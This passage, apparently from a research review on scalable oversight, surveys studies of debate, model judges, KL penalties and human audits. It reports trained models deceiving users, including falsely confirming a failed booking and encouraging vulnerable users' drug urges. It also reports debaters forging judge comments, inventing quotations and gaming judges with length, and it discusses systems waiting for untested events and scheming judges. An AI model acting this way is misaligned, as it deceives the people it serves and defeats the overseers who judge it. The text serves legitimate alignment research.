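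Both studies used a larger reward model in place of people, so they measured only errors that the smaller model made and the larger one didn't, which are the model-only flaws described above. Gao and colleagues point out that people's labels may also differ from what people really want, and their experiment can't measure the resulting damage.

### Simulated users who are easy to fool

People also differ in how easily they are misled, and a system can learn to exploit the few who are most vulnerable. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing users.

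In one setting, the user wanted to book something such as a flight, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chat model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs, and some of them rated it higher when it encouraged those urges. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chat model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often got no worse.

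Williams and colleagues present these ratings as plausible for a minority of real users, not as typical. The vulnerable users were also easy to identify because their descriptions contained strong hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and real users might give fewer clues.

A human model that is accurate for 98% of people could still train a system to harm the other 2%. A model that imitates individuals also gives debaters a reason to tailor their arguments to each person, if they can tell which one it is imitating. Designers could hide the judge's persona from the debaters, as Rahman and colleagues did in one version of their COVID-19 debates.

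Williams and colleagues used a model judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chat model learned subtler manipulation that the judge did not detect.

### Debate against a frozen judge

Debate might protect a weak judge better than a filter, because an opponent can adapt to each new trick. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training two debaters, Alice and Bob, both played by a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The weaker Flash Lite judge stayed frozen. For comparison, they also trained Alice with the judge but no opponent, and with an answer key instead of a judge.

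They tracked how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses has an MCC of about 0. The reward can rise while the MCC falls, as a hypothetical example of a judge assessing 100 answers shows.

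| Stage of training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Late | 68 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.25 |

Much the same happened when Alice trained without an opponent. Her reward rose, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. When Bob criticised her solutions, the MCC took much longer to fall and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

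| Source of the reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The gain of two points is small and is based on four debate runs and three runs without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they consider this overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They think it matters more that accuracy stayed high. On a task without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

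Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments made to look as if the judge or Bob had written them. About 90% of her answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A person would probably ignore such comments, so this flaw seems specific to model judges. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed the problem.

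Tricks like this carry over easily to new problems because they work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical method works only on some. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, Alice's mathematics carried over less well, but her ability to convince the judge declined much less. A few exploitable questions in a training set could therefore do a lot of damage.

Two simpler defences failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, Alice exploited it even faster. When she had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell further.

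Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to bluff by making up quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level she reached with the normal judge and a single critique. A reply made no difference with the normal judge.

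### When the critic exploits the judge

An opponent in a debate also trains against the judge and can learn to exploit it. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but Bob still resorted to bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws.

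The researchers think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. A word limit is one such restriction, but it makes it harder for a critic to explain a subtle mistake. Length may sway people as it does the judge, since AI systems lost much of their persuasive advantage over human debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and length. If so, debaters would need a word limit even with a judge that imitated people accurately.

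Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on maths with a weaker model as judge, had less success in controlling the critic. Kenton and colleagues report that the solutions became more accurate, but that the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because training compares a debater's attempts with one another. A judge that accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones makes many mistakes, but it still rewards right solutions three times as often. The benefit disappears only when the critic wins equally often against right and wrong solutions. Kenton and colleagues also note that the debaters in the other study could already solve most of the problems, and that the researchers had limited the debaters' reasoning, probably to leave them something to learn. This makes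 the two results hard to compare directly.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible reason why critics have so much influence. They extended their experiments on critics and weak judges to maths problems, and reported that debate helped in five of eight tests of paired models. For their strongest pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong.

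Part of this drop is because critics tend to be wrong about the harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepted what the critic said without checking it, although the prompt told the judge to check both sides. The judge and critic also came from the same family of models, so they may have made the same mistakes.

Nobody had trained the critic in those experiments to win. Training like Bob's would reward it for misleading the judge, so the benefits Elasky and colleagues measured might not persist. Telling the truth can also be hard to reward. Bob learned to judge solutions well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for judging them correctly himself, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

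It isn't clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated light training by choosing the solution that a weak judge rated best out of up to 20. On coding problems, this made the solutions more likely to win but less likely to be right. Adding a critic removed the problem, and choosing the critic's most convincing critiques didn't clearly help further. The main experiments covered only 28 questions. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no opponent. Arcadia Alignment suggested that a trained critic may become useful once the solver has learned to exploit an untrained one.

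All four projects used ready-made language models as judges instead of training judges to imitate people. They compared the verdicts with correct answers, so they measured exploitation relative to the truth, not to human judgement. A judge trained on human verdicts would reproduce some human mistakes and add its own where it had too few verdicts to learn from. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters against such a judge, but only for two rounds and with a small model, which may not have been enough to find its flaws.

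### Staying close to an imitation of people

A different safeguard limits how far the system may move from a *base policy*, a model trained to imitate people the designers trust. Training then maximises:

judge's score − λ × KL(system ‖ base policy)

λ controls the weight of the penalty for straying from the base policy. In theory, the penalty gives strong protection because it is infinite for any action that the base policy would never take. In debate, it would also keep arguments close to the kind that people have already judged, where a model judge is most reliable.

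Gao and colleagues found that the penalty affected the true score in much the same way as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, systems trained with the penalty had no higher true scores than systems trained without it.

A limit on total KL divergence also allows large changes in behaviour. If the base policy does something with probability q, a system that always does it has a KL divergence of log(1/q). A limit of 10 therefore allows a system to always do something the base policy does once in 22,000 attempts, and a limit of 20 allows something it does once in 485 million.

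Cohen and colleagues object that an imitator can never predict with certainty what people would do. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is still only 0.01. A system that copies the imitator, taking the action 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and so is not penalized, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

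More data would rule out many such actions in familiar situations, but not in new ones. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the data, with more weight on simpler ones. One explanation is that people behave normally until some event E, which has never happened, and afterwards do whatever earns the most reward. This fits every recording as well as the correct explanation does, so the data can't rule it out. If E and the reward are simple to describe, the explanation keeps a meaningful share of the weight. A system can then wait for E and pursue the reward without limit, while its KL divergence from the imitator stays modest.

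The penalty doesn't depend directly on the amount of data. More recordings help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly. Self-driving cars face a similar problem, since they still meet new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

The proof concerns an imitator that nobody could build, so the researchers also tried a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and a second system, constrained to stay close to Mixtral, played the teacher. The teacher's reward rose with how positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher learned to send empty messages, because the student then often sent an empty reply, which earned a safe, middling score of 0.5.

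The teacher used most of its allowed divergence on the first few silences. By then silence was the pattern in the conversation, so the original Mixtral also predicted more of it, and staying silent added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5 chose Mixtral's original teaching over the trained teacher's 85% of the time with a limit of 10, and 89% with a limit of 20. Longer conversations didn't restore the teacher's normal behavior, which suggests that designers should limit the total divergence rather than the average per word.

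The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a system can exploit a simple behaviour that is unlikely but still possible under its base policy. It doesn't show a system waiting for a new event, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's models and training methods are too weak to show the full effect.

They propose a more cautious base policy, which considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. Suppose three models put the probability of action A at 70%, 60% and 50%, and of action B at 30%, 40% and 50%. The cautious policy gives A 50% and B 30%, and asks a person for help in the remaining 20% of cases. If one of the models is correct, the policy never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Staying close to the policy therefore restrains the system at least as much as staying close to the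 person.

Nobody has found a practical way to build this policy from large language models. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the group might not include the correct model. Their theory predicts that requests for help become rarer over time, but people would still have to be available to answer them.

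## Combining model judgements with a small number of human ones

Even if a model judges nearly every debate, people still have to judge some of them to show where its verdicts differ from theirs. At ten minutes each, 400 human verdicts take about 67 hours, or 40 minutes for each of 100 raters. The value of these verdicts depends on which debates people judge and how the designers use the answers.

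### Choosing which debates people judge

| Where the human labels go | Errors they catch | Errors they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Debates drawn at random | Common ones, even if every model makes them | Rare ones |
| Debates on which several human models disagree | Ones where the existing verdicts fit more than one prediction | Ones that all the models share |
| The newest transcripts, for retraining the judge | Recently learned tricks that fail on people | Tricks that also work on people |

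With 400 random audits, the chance of missing a trick is only 2% if it appears in 1% of debates, but 67% if it appears in 0.1%. Training can soon make such a rare trick common. Auditors may also stop paying attention. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that it is hard to stay alert for rare failures when nearly everything is fine.

Designers could instead audit more heavily where they expect errors. Elasky and colleagues found that accepting a wrong answer accounted for at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 test conditions. Training also amplifies this error, so it makes sense to audit accepted answers more often than rejected ones. But the balance varies, and one weak pair of models accepted wrong answers about as often as it rejected correct ones.

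Disagreement between models is an easy way to find doubtful cases, but only if the models make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best of its ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single model, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found that correlated errors made disagreement between models an unreliable signal. Models of human judgement trained on the same verdicts would probably share even more errors.

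Retraining on the newest transcripts deals with tricks as they appear. It makes sense to keep the older verdicts too, as DAgger does, or the judge may become vulnerable to old tricks again. Designers also need to set aside some new verdicts for testing, because a judge will look too accurate on debates it has just trained on.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses disagreement between models to decide when to ask the person. Like the cautious policy described earlier, which builds on this method, the imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. It gives each model a weight, which it updates only when the person acts. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model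 and all those ranked above it.

Suppose four models have weights of 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%, and α is 0.05. The 6% model counts, because 6 is more than 5% of 96, but the 4% model doesn't, because 4 is less than 5% of 100.

The main guarantee limits how often it asks. If |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the weight that the correct model had at the start, then:

expected total of (chance of asking)³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

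The total is finite even if the imitator runs forever, so the chance of asking has to shrink towards zero. With a probability of at least 1 − α/w, the correct model always stays among those the imitator considers. As long as it does, the imitator's own choices converge on the person's, and events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely. This last protection is fairly weak, because the upper bound on an event's probability falls only with a power of the logarithm of its probability under the person.

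In the paper's toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the imitator has 531,441 models of her. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which included a request, the imitator consulted the agent about 487 times, or on 4% of requests. No client left in any of 20 runs. The theory is far less informative about how soon the questions stop, because the right-hand side of the formula comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight.

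The guarantees also depend on three assumptions:

- One of the imitator's models has to be exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic.
- The designers have to set α well below w, although they don't know w.
- The world has to respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the person took it.

Amplification comes close to meeting the last of these, since X's answer to a subquestion should not depend on whether H or H' asks it. Unlike DAgger, the method also works on tasks that never restart. But if all its models mispredicted H in the same way, H' would act on that prediction without asking H.

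### Correcting the model's average

Random audits can also correct the model's average verdict, using a method called *prediction-powered inference*:

estimate = model's average over all cases + average of (human verdict − model verdict) over the audited cases

Suppose a model judge accepts Alice's answer in 72% of 10,000 debates, and people audit 400 of them. In 10% of the audits only the model accepts her answer, and in 4% only the person does. People therefore accept her answer 6 points less often than the model does in the audits, so across all the debates they would accept it about 72 − 6 = 66% of the time.

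Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. They average the model's verdicts over the unaudited cases only, which makes almost no difference here. If p is the model's acceptance rate over n debates, d the share of the m audits on which person and model disagree, and b the average difference, then:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

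= 0.72 × 0.28/10,000 + (0.14 − 0.0036)/400 ≈ 0.00036

The standard error is the square root of this variance, or 1.9 percentage points. Reaching the same precision with human labels alone would take 0.66 × 0.34/0.00036, or about 620 labels. The table compares this method with other ways of using the same data.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's verdicts, uncorrected | 72% | 0.4 points | Wrong by 6 points |
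| 400 human labels alone | 66% | 2.4 points | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 66% | 2.6 points | 320 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 66% | 1.9 points | 620 |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimate | 66% | 1.8 points | 720 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the audits to estimate how often the model accepts what people accept and rejects what they reject, then uses those two rates to convert the model's acceptance rate into an estimate of the human one. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this correction is always less precise than the prediction-powered estimate. In this example, it is worse than ignoring the model. The tuned version of the prediction-powered estimate multiplies the model's contribution by a factor, about 0.69 here, chosen to minimise the variance.

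Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audits. Even unlimited extra model verdicts would reduce the standard error of the untuned estimate only from 1.90 to 1.85 points.

The gain also depends on how well the model predicts people's verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation with human verdicts of at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about 1.5. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.46. In the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people 67.9% of the time, which corresponds to a squared correlation of only about 0.06. With a judge like that, 400 audits would be worth about 420 human labels after tuning and only 260 without it. The result might be better in a test where the model and the people read the same transcripts.

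The formula assumes the audits are a random sample. If designers are more likely to audit some debates than others, they must weight each result by the inverse of that debate's chance of selection. Suppose models disagree on 1,000 of the 10,000 debates, and people audit 200 of these and 200 of the rest. If the average difference is −30 points in the disputed debates and −3.3 points in the others, the correct overall difference is still −6. A simple average of the 400 audits would give −16.7, and therefore an estimate of 55%.

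Weighting can make the estimate less stable, because a few rarely selected cases can influence it heavily. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this by tuning the model's contribution separately for each pair of systems it compares. In simulations, the average contribution approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one.

The correction applies only to the average verdict, not to individual ones. Debaters learn from differences in reward between attempts, so subtracting six points from every reward would not affect what they learn. The designers need to know whether the gap between model and people is larger for some kinds of argument, such as long ones. Splitting 400 audits evenly between ten kinds of argument leaves 40 for each, with a standard error of almost six points, so the audits would detect only large gaps.

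### When the debaters change

The correction of −6 points was estimated from the debaters' audited transcripts. Suppose the debaters then learn a trick that works only on the model, and the share of answers that only the model accepts rises from 10% to 25%. The model now accepts 87% of answers, while people still accept 66%. The old correction would give an estimate of 81%, which is 15 points too high, but the calculated standard error would still be about 1.9 points and so would not reveal the mistake.

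Changing the debate format may not remove the need for new audits. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge and let Alice reply to Bob, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones started lower but declined about as fast as the normal judge's did with a single critique. Retraining the judge also invalidates the old correction, since the new judge makes different mistakes.

Auditing 400 debates after each of 1,000 training steps would take 400,000 human verdicts, or about 33 working years. Auditing every 50 steps would take 8,000 verdicts, or about 1,300 hours. Smaller checks in between could still reveal a sudden change. In the example, 100 audits would find about 25 answers that only the model accepted, compared with about 10 before the change.

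### Errors that people share

All these methods treat the human verdict as correct, so they miss errors that people and the model share. With more labels, they would only estimate people's mistaken verdict more precisely. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about using AI agents for safety research, argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

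Asking raters to explain their verdicts may not reveal that a rhetorical trick swayed them. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 121 of 196 verdicts (62%) went to the debater who used such a trick. Only 13 of 194 written explanations alluded to the trick, and 8 of those 13 judges sided with that debater anyway. Judges who noticed a flaw in the reasoning did somewhat better: 9 of 19 sided with that debater. These groups are small, but the results suggest that checking an argument's logic helps more than sensing that something is wrong.

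In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving looks for a debate protocol that could tolerate systematic errors in human judgement. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may choose a rule that marks up to that fraction of questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win only with an argument that survives errors on any such set of questions.

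It is hard to decide which questions ε refers to. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer most debates into that 1%. Designers could then infer almost nothing about the error rate in debates from the error rate on ordinary questions. They can observe which questions the debaters ask people, but they still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

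Readers of Irving's post raised two further problems. One asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. Someone suggested in reply comparing ordinary raters with teams of experts who have more time, or raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly. They conceded that the second method sets ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe. Another reader pointed out that the answers relevant to any one question may be a tiny fraction of all answers. Bob could then overrule every one of them, and Alice would lose even when she was right.

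In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) compares oversight to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which someone supervises an agent who knows more than they do and whose work they see only in part. He similarly argues that when a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposes *debate by jury*, in which several people judge each debate.

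Juries help if the jurors' errors are largely uncorrelated, but they can make shared errors worse. The table shows how often a jury's majority is wrong if each juror decides alone.

| Share of people whom the argument fools | One judge wrong | Jury of 3 wrong | Jury of 11 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 92% |

Jurors who never speak to each other still have correlated errors if the same arguments fool most of them. Debaters have an incentive to look for such arguments, and a larger jury makes these arguments win more reliably. A useful jury therefore needs people who are fooled by different arguments, perhaps because of their training or background, rather than just more people.

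Carro and colleagues tested several questions about juries that Voudouris, Witte and Akata had raised in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). They found that voting helped people but not panels drawn from a single model, where voting preserved the error when most members shared a false belief. Carro and colleagues caution that their results show only how juries do on average, because their debaters defended assigned statements. Voudouris and his co-authors consider it crucial to know how juries do on the worst claims that debaters can steer them towards.

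### Human judgement in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest, and further training during use is supposed to keep it so. The sketch includes two separate claims, that human judgement (H) has limited systematic error compared with reality and that the simulated judge (S), which imitates H, has limited systematic error compared with H. Random errors in either should average out over training.

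Trial debates with people would support the claim about H. In mathematics, researchers could compare human verdicts with known answers, although good results there may not carry over to other subjects. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, because they expect people to be less biased about technical research. Excluding these questions makes the argument easier to support but leaves out decisions such as how to weigh a transit system's costs now against its costs in thirty years.

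For the claim about S, they mainly consider a judge that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent, and they would look for evidence that the judge can't do this. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that an honest but exploitable judge is at least as pressing a concern. Regular human audits of recent debates would test for both problems, unless a scheming judge could tell which debates people would audit.

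While the agent is in use, every answer or action goes through a debate, and the system retrains after every k decisions. This *online training* suits low-stakes settings, where no single decision can do much harm. If one decision can cost at most $50 and the system retrains every 1,000 decisions, at most $50,000 is at risk between updates. Writing ρ for the largest loss from one decision, T for the number of decisions and ε′ for the error rate that remains after successful debate training, the total loss compared with an aligned system is, up to a constant factor, at most:

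ρk√T + ρε′T

When the number of decisions quadruples, the first term doubles and the second quadruples. The first term covers changes in behaviour that online training can correct. The second includes mistakes that the judge rewards, which retraining with the same judge won't remove because it keeps the agent's behaviour in line with S, not with H. Keeping S close to H takes new human verdicts.

As an extra check on the agent's final research paper, a version of the model debates whether it contains false claims, and the company uses the paper only if it passes all n debates. If each debate independently missed a flaw 10% of the time, five debates would all miss it in one of every 100,000 flawed papers. But if the flaw is in the judge's blind spot, all five would probably miss it.

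Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques don't make the overall argument strong and expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. They suggest giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute proposes experiments on much of this in its agenda. It asks whether training improves when raters' confident verdicts get more weight, when designers pool several raters' verdicts, or when raters discuss a case first. It also asks whether people ignore AI assistants or follow them too readily. This last question matters for audits, because a rater who simply follows an assistant built on the model judge would reproduce the errors the audit is meant to find.

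Giving raters more time per verdict would mean collecting fewer labels. In the worked example, doubling the time would halve the audits to 200 and raise the standard error from 1.9 to 2.6 points. This would be worthwhile if the extra time removed even a few points of systematic error, because collecting more quick verdicts cannot remove that error.

UK AISI also wants to run debate protocols with people in the AI systems' roles. One candidate is *prover–estimator debate*, in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The safety case relies on this protocol, which the agenda describes as untested in practice. The agenda also calls for experiments on stability, meaning whether a debate's result stays the same when people's answers change slightly.
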